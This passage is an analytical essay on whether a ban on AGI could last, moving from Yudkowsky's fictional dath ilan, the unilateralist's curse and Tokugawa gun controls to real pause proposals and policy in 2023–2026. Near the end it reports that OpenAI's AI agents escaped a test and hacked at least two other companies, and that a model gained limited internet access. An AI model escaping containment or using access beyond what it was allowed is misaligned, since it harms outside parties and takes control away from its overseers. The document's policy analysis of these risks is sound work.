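Dath ilan controls both chips and research, which Yudkowsky usually attributes to its people being better at coordination. The broader term is civilizational competence, a society's ability to see its large problems, agree on a response and carry it out. But dath ilan also has a single government, no outside rivals, widely shared values and an early start, and an equally competent civilization could lack all of these.

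### What dath ilan has besides competence

Dath ilan has a single government and no rivals, so it needs no treaties and faces no race to build AGI. Shared values matter because people who agree on how dangerous AGI is may still disagree about how much danger to accept. The Keepers acted before fast computers were common, so few people had to give up a business or a career.

The early start may be the hardest advantage to copy, because a society would have to become competent before it became able to build AGI. By the time somebody in dath ilan understood the danger, the schools already taught everyone the mathematics of cooperation and the public trusted the Keepers. A society that reached this point fifty years later might start where Earth is now, with powerful chips in private hands and most of the basic methods published.

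We can isolate the effect of competence by imagining a planet with ten independent countries, each as well run as dath ilan and able to build AGI.

### When a sensible government would build AGI

Suppose one of these governments compares building AGI with leaving things as they are. The country gains *G* if AGI goes well and loses *L* if it causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, building is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average, which is positive as long as *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is ten times the gain, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

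Competence helps a government estimate *q*, but it doesn't determine *G* and *L*. Two governments could agree that the risk is 5 percent and make opposite choices. One that cared only about its living citizens might judge the loss to be ten times as large as the gain and therefore build AGI. Another that also cared about everyone who might ever be born would put the loss far higher and refuse. A government that is losing a war, or whose people are dying in an epidemic, would also be more willing to build because it has less to lose.

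Governments with the same values could also disagree about the risk. If their threshold were 9 percent, a government that put the risk at 5 percent would build AGI and one that put it at 10 percent would not. Neither would be making an obvious mistake, since both figures fall within the range Grace reports for the median AI researcher.

Suppose each of the ten governments independently has a 10 percent chance of judging the risk to be below its threshold. The chance that all ten hold back is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance that at least one builds. To bring that down to 10 percent, each government's chance of deciding to build would have to be about 1 percent.

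### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this problem arises even when everyone wants what is best for the world. If any member of a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the act decides whether it happens, and in a large group that person is probably too optimistic. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful act is worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

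In their main example, the act has a true value of −1, and people's estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the act is worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. Others may have kept the same secret for the same reason. Rotblat's vow was sincere, but when war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

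Competence greatly reduces these errors. If the ten governments' estimates varied half as much, each would have only a 2.3 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build, and the chance that at least one did so would fall from 82 percent to 21 percent. But if all ten reconsidered every 25 years for three centuries, they would make 120 decisions. If these were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 94 percent.

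The obvious reply is that competent governments wouldn't judge independently. They would share their evidence, and their estimates would converge. If all ten reached the same conclusion, the chance that any of them builds AGI would fall from 65 percent back to 10 percent. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the stronger result that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same assumptions and all know one another's conclusions.

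This reply probably removes much of the problem. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and that sharing the facts can itself be dangerous. A government that believed it had found a safe way to build AGI might be unable to prove this without explaining how to build it. Agreement also makes governments more likely to share the same mistake. If ten governments relied on the same flawed safety argument, all ten would be wrong and none would object.

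Even governments that couldn't communicate could allow for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, points out that a government's choice matters only if all the others hold back, which is itself a reason for that government to doubt its own optimism. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to be safe or disastrous, that the possible gain and loss are equal, and that each of 15 governments has evidence that is right 75 percent of the time. If AGI is disastrous and every government follows its own evidence, at least one will build it 99 percent of the time. If they all allow for the curse, that falls to about 43 percent, according to the essay's formula. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

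In the same model, none of the 15 governments would go ahead if the loss were ten times the gain. Even after favourable evidence, each would see a 25 percent chance of disaster, far above the 9 percent it would accept. Competent governments that regarded extinction as far worse than delay could therefore be fairly safe for a long time. The danger would come from a government with different values, or one that became very confident that its own design was safe.

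*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the consensus have done much good, citing Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour such people. A civilization with a mistaken ban on AGI would need dissenters to point out the mistake. One reader of the essay suggested that people should think for themselves but act together. The ten countries could do this if they argued openly about the ban and then voted on it. Dath ilan can't do this because its public doesn't know there is anything to argue about.

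A single government avoids the problem of ten governments deciding at once, but over a long enough period it is also a series of decision-makers, as in Heninger's handovers between generations. Ten handovers, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending the ban, again give a 65 percent chance of failure. Later leaders can at least read what earlier leaders thought, if someone kept the records and gives them access.

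### What fifty quiet years would prove

The simplest way to estimate how long a ban would last is to assume the same small chance of failure every year. If that chance is *r*, the ban lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 50 years | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
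| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Most people who lived for thirty years under a ban with a 1 percent yearly risk of failure would never see it fail, but it would almost certainly fail within a thousand years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, the ban would need a yearly risk of no more than about 0.01 percent. The forecast that dath ilan will revive its dead leaves a 3 percent chance for all kinds of failure combined. If the Basement, dath ilan's secret AGI project, needs another century, the yearly risk from all causes can be no more than about 0.03 percent.

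Fifty years without a failure would not be enough to confirm that a ban's annual risk of failure is as low as 0.01 percent. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating such risks, which starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After *n* years without a failure, the rule puts the chance of failure in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). After fifty years that is 1/52, or about 2 percent. The estimate would fall to 0.01 percent only after almost ten thousand years without a failure.

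Laplace's rule uses only the record, so a society that understood its institutions well could reasonably be more confident than the rule implies. But the record would add little to that confidence, because fifty years without a failure are only 1.6 times as likely when the yearly risk is 0.01 percent as when it is 1 percent.

The assumption of constant risk is also too simple. A ban might be most fragile in its first years, before people get used to it, or it might weaken later as computers improve and the original fears fade. Wars and economic crises would concentrate the danger in a few bad years. The true risk is also uncertain and might be very low. For that reason, after fifty quiet years, Laplace's rule gives the ban about a 5 percent chance of reaching its thousandth year, far more than a steady risk of 1 percent a year would allow.

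A failure might also be repairable. Suppose that building AGI takes both fast chips and a forbidden algorithm, that the control on each has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and that the authorities need five years to restore a failed control. Both controls would then be down at the same time only about once in a thousand years. This is a strong argument for having more than one control, as dath ilan does. But the calculation assumes that the controls fail independently, and a revolution could end both on the same day. It also assumes that the authorities can restore both controls, and although they can close a chip factory again, they can't make people forget an algorithm.

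### The guns of Tokugawa Japan

People often cite Japan's restrictions on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, as proof that a country can give up a decisive weapon for centuries. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) traces most English-language versions of this story to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free.

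Historians of Japan have rejected the claim because the archives record large numbers of guns. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000, while the domain's warriors had only 200. In 1745, the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period.

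The shoguns achieved something more limited, but it may be more relevant to AI. In 1607 they made Nagahama the only authorized centre for making guns, and its gunsmiths needed permission to sell them. The government later paid the gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they wouldn't look for illegal customers. In Sakai, another centre of the trade, the number of gunsmiths fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715. Japanese officials had known since 1643 about the flintlock, a more modern gun that needed no burning cord, but it never spread. The country kept its old guns and largely stopped improving them, much as a ban on AGI might leave existing AI models in use.

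People also rarely used these guns on one another. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not fire on each other. Villages controlled their own guns closely, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish. In a 1610 order, the government threatened to destroy the whole village if villagers used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water.

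People still evaded the restrictions. When officials surveyed the guns in Kishū, they recorded about 7,000 for hunting and scaring animals off crops, and confiscated about 8,000 more. In the early nineteenth century, they found so many hidden guns that they offered to register them without punishing the owners. The amnesty was sensible because a few thousand extra hunting guns didn't threaten the government, but a ban on AGI would fail if people violated it on anything like that scale.

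It is also unclear how much of the stagnation was deliberate. Galindo García attributes it partly to regulation and partly to a lack of demand. Villagers wanted guns that would frighten wild boar, and lords wanted handsome ones to carry in processions. With no wars to fight, nobody urgently needed a better gun, whereas people would still want AGI.

After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate needed modern weapons quickly. It was too weak to rearm Japan alone and had to let the regional lords buy weapons too, which risked making them too powerful to control. The shogunate fell within fifteen years. Japan had a single dominant government for about 250 years, but it still had rivals overseas who had kept improving their guns.

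### How dath ilan's ban could fail from within

No foreign power could force dath ilan to end its ban, so the ban would have to fail from within. The most likely cause may be that later leaders stop understanding why it exists. A successful ban produces no evidence that it was needed. After two centuries without a catastrophe, a new generation could reasonably wonder whether the danger had ever existed, even with all the original documents.

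In *mad investor chaos*, a Legislator in dath ilan must read each ordinary regulation aloud and accept personal responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, another must do the same, or the regulation lapses. This is a good way to remove pointless rules after people have forgotten the reasons for them, but it is risky for a rule whose purpose is secret. If Legislators served for 20 years each, a ban lasting three centuries would need 15 in a row to take responsibility for it, and each would have to learn the secret or trust the Keepers. The story doesn't specify whether the controls on AGI depend on this procedure.

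The Keepers are supposed to remember the reasons on everyone else's behalf. Telling more people the secret makes a leak more likely, but a small group could more easily lose or distort it. If the two million people estimated earlier for the Basement all knew, each of them could have at most a 1 in 200 million chance per year of causing a serious leak if the total yearly risk were to stay at 1 percent. Unless people could be that reliable, the project would have to tell most of them very little.

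People outside the project could also discover AGI. In Brennan's *dark ilan*, the fan fiction about the cheese inspector Vellam, one in ten people at the Basement had worked out the secret before they arrived. At that rate, two million people would include 200,000 such discoverers. Dath ilan recruits them, which works as long as they report what they have found. Vellam kept his discovery secret for two years and came forward only because he preferred isolation to his job.

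Competence makes rediscovery more likely. Dath ilan teaches everyone to notice when an explanation doesn't fit, and its average intelligence keeps rising, so each generation should be better at uncovering the secret. The same education should make people more careful with it. Yudkowsky assumes the second effect is much stronger, and he may be right about most people, but the ban could still fail because of the least careful person able to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

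The guardians themselves might become corrupt. Dath ilan protects against this by spending more on preparing to defeat its own military than on the military itself, if the annual festivals are counted. A Keeper can also stop the government from firing the head of the military for refusing to crush a rebellion. Keltham explains that when people don't trust a power, they should put it in one person's hands, record every use of it, and have somebody else review the record.

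The AGI policy is hard to reconcile with that principle, because only people who know the secret can review it. Corrupt Keepers could also use its surveillance to protect themselves. The public can check whether Keepers' ordinary forecasts come true, but it can't test a warning that everyone heeds.

Brennan's story makes this criticism as a joke. Vellam takes his doubts about the Great Screen to a Keeper, who eventually admits that he is right. The universe is already full of unaligned superintelligences, and the Screen hides the evidence that people used to make bargains with them. AGI is only a minor secret, which the Keepers use to test people's character. The Keepers have sworn never to lie, but they may mislead people with true statements, and the people on the project have accepted the wrong explanation. Real guardians would presumably be hiding something less exotic, but people who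 have learned to accept secrecy for one good reason would find it very hard to notice when the reason had changed.

Finally, a later generation could fully understand the danger but care less about it. It might want the benefits of AGI more than its ancestors did, or worry less about people not yet born. Schools can pass on values, but a rule can fade even while the institution behind it survives. The Catholic Church condemned lending money at interest in the Middle Ages and had stopped enforcing the prohibition by the nineteenth century.

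Dath ilan's best protection against changing values may be that it freezes its dead. Bostrom's case against a long wait is that most people now alive would die before AGI could help them. In dath ilan, people expect to benefit even if they die during the wait, so a selfish citizen still has good reason to be patient. Citizens also have frozen parents and grandparents, whom a badly made AGI would destroy. All of this requires people to believe that the freezing works, but not to be unusually altruistic or intelligent. On Earth, where hardly anyone is frozen, each generation would sacrifice much more by waiting.

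### Whether only AGI could make a ban permanent

Human institutions may fail too often to keep a ban for a thousand years, but machines might do better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They use "lock-in" for the point after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to change. Their examples of goals an institution could preserve include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

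They begin with the reasons past governments failed, such as foreign attack, the death of leaders, new technologies that changed people's values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AGI systems need not age, but one analysis they cite suggests this matters less than people think, since the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. If loyal machines did the work of soldiers and police, a rebellion could no longer succeed by winning those people over.

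The machines would also have to keep their original goals. An institution could store many copies of a system that understood its founders' intentions, and use error-correcting codes to repair damaged data. When a difficult question came up, it could start a fresh copy that hadn't had a chance to drift, or ask many copies and follow the majority. This would let it consult something like the first Keepers indefinitely, instead of relying on successors who might misunderstand them. A very cautious institution could also halt technological and even philosophical progress, so that its systems rarely met anything unfamiliar.

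Finnveden and colleagues describe what may be feasible and do not predict that anyone will do it. They assume that researchers can solve alignment, which nobody has done, and they are less sure that goals would never drift than that the data would survive. But if they are broadly right, a society that wants to ban AGI forever has a serious problem, because the best tool for enforcing the ban is AGI. A government that used AGI to stop everyone else from building it would have a monopoly, which is closer to nuclear non-proliferation than to never building AGI at all.

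There may be a way around this, since they think that AI well short of human ability in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability. Narrower systems could watch data centres and keep records without being able to run a government. But that would leave in charge people who still retire, die and change their minds.

A ban could also gradually become more stable. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. Leaders of a world government who had secured power for a few decades could use that time to secure it for longer. Suppose a ban began with a 1 percent yearly risk of failure, and its guardians managed to halve the risk every 50 years. It would have about a 49 percent chance of never failing, whereas a constant 1 percent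 risk would make eventual failure certain.

No historical institution is known to have kept reducing its risk of collapse in this way. This is more plausible for a society with AGI, which could copy its guardians, than for one that has to train new Keepers every generation. Stability would also protect bad decisions. If the guardians had become corrupt or the ban had been a mistake, each improvement in stability would make the problem harder to correct.

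Dath ilan plans to end its ban once the Basement finishes its work, and an aligned AGI could then prevent a dangerous one. But the people in charge then might be able to lock in their values for millions of years. The Keepers would therefore have to preserve their own judgment and honesty through generations of secrecy, which is harder than keeping the ban.

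## What proposals to pause or halt frontier AI would need

People on Earth who want to restrain frontier AI have no Keepers or world government to work through. They use open letters, bills and draft treaties to propose anything from a wait of two or three months between models to a worldwide halt lasting decades. Many of them worry mainly about superintelligence, and would stop AGI mostly because it could help build superintelligence.

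### From six months to an indefinite halt

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, which also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause. None of the leading companies paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

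Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He proposed a limit on training compute that would be lowered as algorithms improved. Governments would track every graphics chip sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war.

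*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes a period between these two. National laws and licences would keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly by forbidding AI systems that improve other AI systems. Meanwhile, governments would create international institutions strong enough to survive the rivalries between them, and only then start building very powerful AI that people could control. The 20 years are a target, and a limit on compute alone probably could not delay superintelligence that long.

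The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets no end date for the ban it proposes. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed the statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Requiring public support is unusual because it could keep the ban in place even if every scientist were satisfied. The statement is a few lines long and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or decide whether the conditions had been met.

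### A treaty led by the United States and China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is far more detailed than any other proposal. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers and could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, for up to 30 days.

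The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold for regulating a model. A developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could also train existing models further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. Because some existing models already exceed the upper limit, Scher and colleagues compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships.

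The draft also limits unsupervised chips. Within 120 days, the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a declared site that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone cheating with a cluster below the chip limit would therefore need about two years to break the training limit, though better algorithms could make a smaller run dangerous.

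These limits leave no margin if a machine can learn as efficiently as a person. The middle estimate for thirty years of human brain activity is also 10^24 FLOP, and a training run at Byrnes's lower estimate for AGI, 10^21 FLOP, would need no approval. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would fail if a new kind of AI needed far less compute, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

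They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to prove that someone broke a rule about chips, training or methods. This is a clever way around the difficulty of defining what to ban, though it would treat some harmless projects as attempts to build superintelligence. The technical body could exempt work it judged safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

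#### Checking and enforcing it

Each country would give the technical body a register of its large clusters, with the location and, where possible, the serial number of every chip, and update it every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without two weeks' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared clusters by tracking chip sales and electricity use and following up tips from whistleblowers.

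The United States and China would each keep gathering their own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the joint body. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because nobody can reliably check remotely what a chip is doing. Taiwan is a particular problem because it makes nearly all AI chips and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

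Countries that stayed out of the agreement would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project directly. Every member would have to help with these measures or at least not obstruct them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less of its members, because it can still work if another country occasionally acquires nuclear weapons.

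#### How it would end

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it: researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls exist against misuse. They would also want a single AI project, monitored by the whole world, to be ready to proceed cautiously. This project would resemble dath ilan's Basement, but it would be public and have foreign inspectors.

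None of the conditions comes with a test for whether it has been met, such as how many years of success would be enough. Researchers who could not legally train powerful models might also struggle to show that their methods worked on them. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but someone would have to decide how dangerous a model researchers could build for that purpose.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might fail if leaders who suspected a secret project decided it was safer to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly about a German atomic bomb in 1939, and he was mistaken about the danger. Good inspections would reduce such fears, but inspectors can never prove that no secret project exists. Scher and colleagues also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and they suggest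 starting with exchanges of information, then adding restrictions as support for them grows.

### Yudkowsky on law and force

In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that attacks on AI companies are wrong and would achieve nothing, because if one executive or company stopped, others would buy the same chips and hire the same researchers. He also argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death from superintelligence rather than save 5 percent of the people it would kill.

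The same argument counts against national bans. When politicians asked Yudkowsky about a ban on new American data centres, he replied that a superintelligence built abroad would be just as deadly. The politicians later added limits on chip exports. He wants the expensive chips that train and run large AI systems gathered into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres.

Yudkowsky defends using force to maintain a ban on frontier AI, provided the force is predictable and avoidable. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, he thinks the great powers should warn it, then destroy the building with conventional weapons if it refused to shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk. He wants governments to state the threat plainly in advance, because he thinks wars have started when leaders such as Saddam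 Hussein misread diplomatic warnings.

Stating the threat plainly would prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not make the threat credible. Other governments did not use force to stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb, and they would use it against a data centre only if their leaders feared AI much more than they feared North Korean nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky says this too, so his plan depends on persuading those leaders.

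He also answers the objection that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Some people expected in the 1940s that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, and they were wrong. Hardly anyone would notice a law against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips into an illegal data centre. This is a good reply as long as AGI needs such a data centre, but it would fail once a gaming computer was enough.

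### What AI companies and Congress have proposed

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably explains why OpenAI could endorse the letter.

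A bill announced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence without a time limit and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty." The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban.

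The bill defines superintelligence to include any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI. Some would say it describes models already on sale, an objection made in the title of Reason magazine's November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The draft treaty's numerical limits are cruder, but a company can tell in advance whether it would break them.

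Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he thinks AI is now improving so fast that companies must slow down, and he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside each company.

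The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. A 60-day wait would still allow six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait four. The rule wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be, so it might give safety researchers time without holding back AGI for long.

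Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei and Casar disagree about nearly everything else in this debate, but both want the law to treat AI that builds AI as a special danger, so such a rule may have a better chance of passing than a general halt.

### How the proposals compare with dath ilan

| Proposal | What it stops | For how long | Whom it binds | How anyone would check | What ends it | Nearest mechanism in dath ilan |
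|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least 6 months | AI companies, voluntarily | No method given | The date | A halt to open work |
| *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | Large training runs | Indefinitely | Everyone, including armies | Tracking of all graphics chips | No date | Worldwide halts and surveillance |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | 20 years | Countries that pass the laws | Licences and limits on compute | New institutions, then better science | A delay with a planned way out |
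| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | No date | Everyone, in principle | No method given | Scientific consensus and public support | Waiting until alignment is solved |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and some research | Possibly decades | Member countries, with pressure on the rest | Chip registers, inspectors and spies | Proven safety methods and a monitored project | Control of chips and research, then a Basement |
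| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* | Further growth in AI's abilities | No date | Everyone | Supervised data centres | No stated condition | Powerful computers in a few places |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not stated | Nobody yet | Tools still to be built | Not stated | Plans made before an emergency |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Ban without end, temporary pause | People and companies under American law | A new federal agency | For the pause, working rules | Halts ordered by legislators |
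| Amodei | Fast self-improvement | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at a time | Frontier companies | Audits and embedded evaluators | The end of each wait | Slowing a technology down |

None of these proposals would hide the idea of AGI, erase the history of computing, or ask legislators to vote without hearing the reasons. They also would not move a fifth of the world's most intelligent people into a secret project, steer children away from programming, or slow down ordinary computers. The draft treaty comes closest to dath ilan's secrecy because it would ban people from publishing certain research, but the ban itself would be public.

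Secrecy would achieve little now because the basic methods are already published and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a public warning. Publicity also has advantages that dath ilan gave up. Outsiders can point out mistakes in a public ban, later generations can read the arguments for it, and publicity is the only way to win a vote in a democracy. But a government can't explain why AGI would be so dangerous without also explaining how powerful it would be, and some listeners will want that power.

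The lack of a single government is a much bigger problem. Dath ilan has to watch only its own citizens, whereas rival countries also have to watch each other. They need something inspectors can count, so nearly every proposal with a serious plan for checking compliance relies on chips. They also need a way to deal with a country that refuses to join, and every serious plan for a worldwide ban ultimately relies on sanctions or a threat of force. Greater honesty or intelligence would reduce these needs but not remove them.

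### What governments, companies and voters have done

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training briefly. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a test and hacked at least two other companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

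These pauses resemble the moratorium on recombinant DNA because the people doing the work chose to stop briefly and expected to resume. OpenAI also had a specific fault to fix. A halt until researchers solved alignment would have no such clear endpoint, and the company's competitors would keep working.

American voters have been more willing to oppose data centres, though mostly for reasons other than AI safety. On November 3 they voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complain mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the issue has united Sanders with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. This opposition helps anyone who wants to restrict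 AI, but a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. Cheaper electricity and cleaner cooling would also satisfy many of these voters without making AI any safer.

Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would halt new data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Neither of his bills has become law.

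President Trump has chosen self-regulation through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on September 29. The one-page document, which he called "morally binding", provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The same day, Trump ordered federal officials to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which is also the name of what Sanders wants to ban.

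*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan has been poorly received outside his company. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Trump could veto any bill they passed.

China's government has also concentrated on using AI. A national plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI devices and agents through more than 90 percent of the economy's key areas by 2030. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, which would coordinate rules and share the technology with poorer countries. Neither policy involves a halt. The most hopeful sign, though small, is that Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Argentina and Brazil also began with modest contacts, but by then neither government was racing to finish a bomb.

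### Regulatory capture and the fear of China

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for example through rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In September, Sacks had also asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

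The companies answer that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone else. Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis as saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei has said much the same about other countries. This argument is convincing for a long halt but weaker for a short one, because OpenAI stopped for eleven days without a law requiring it and Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait.

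The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals much better than others. Anthropic would keep operating under Amodei's law, and could probably afford auditors more easily than a new competitor. The draft treaty would end every company's frontier business, including Anthropic's, so it is hard to see which of them would profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the pace. An elected legislature could answer that objection by taking the idea and writing the rules itself.

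Rivalry with China is a more serious obstacle. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. These aims conflict, because the chip controls push China towards building its own supply chain. The draft treaty avoids the conflict by making China an equal partner and reserving export controls for countries that don't join. But this would require the United States to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the plan's drawbacks.

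Yudkowsky replies that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they hated each other, because neither expected to benefit from a nuclear war. But both kept their own weapons, whereas an AI halt would also bind the two countries leading in AI. Those two would agree only if both thought AGI was more likely to destroy them than to help them win.

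### Whether a stated exit makes a halt easier to keep

Critics such as Barnett also fear that a pause would never end. Scher and colleagues answer that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and that leaders could shorten it later. Their voting rule makes shortening it difficult. If the United States and China both had to agree before the council could lift the restrictions, either could keep them in place. A country that was behind when the halt began might have good reason to do so.

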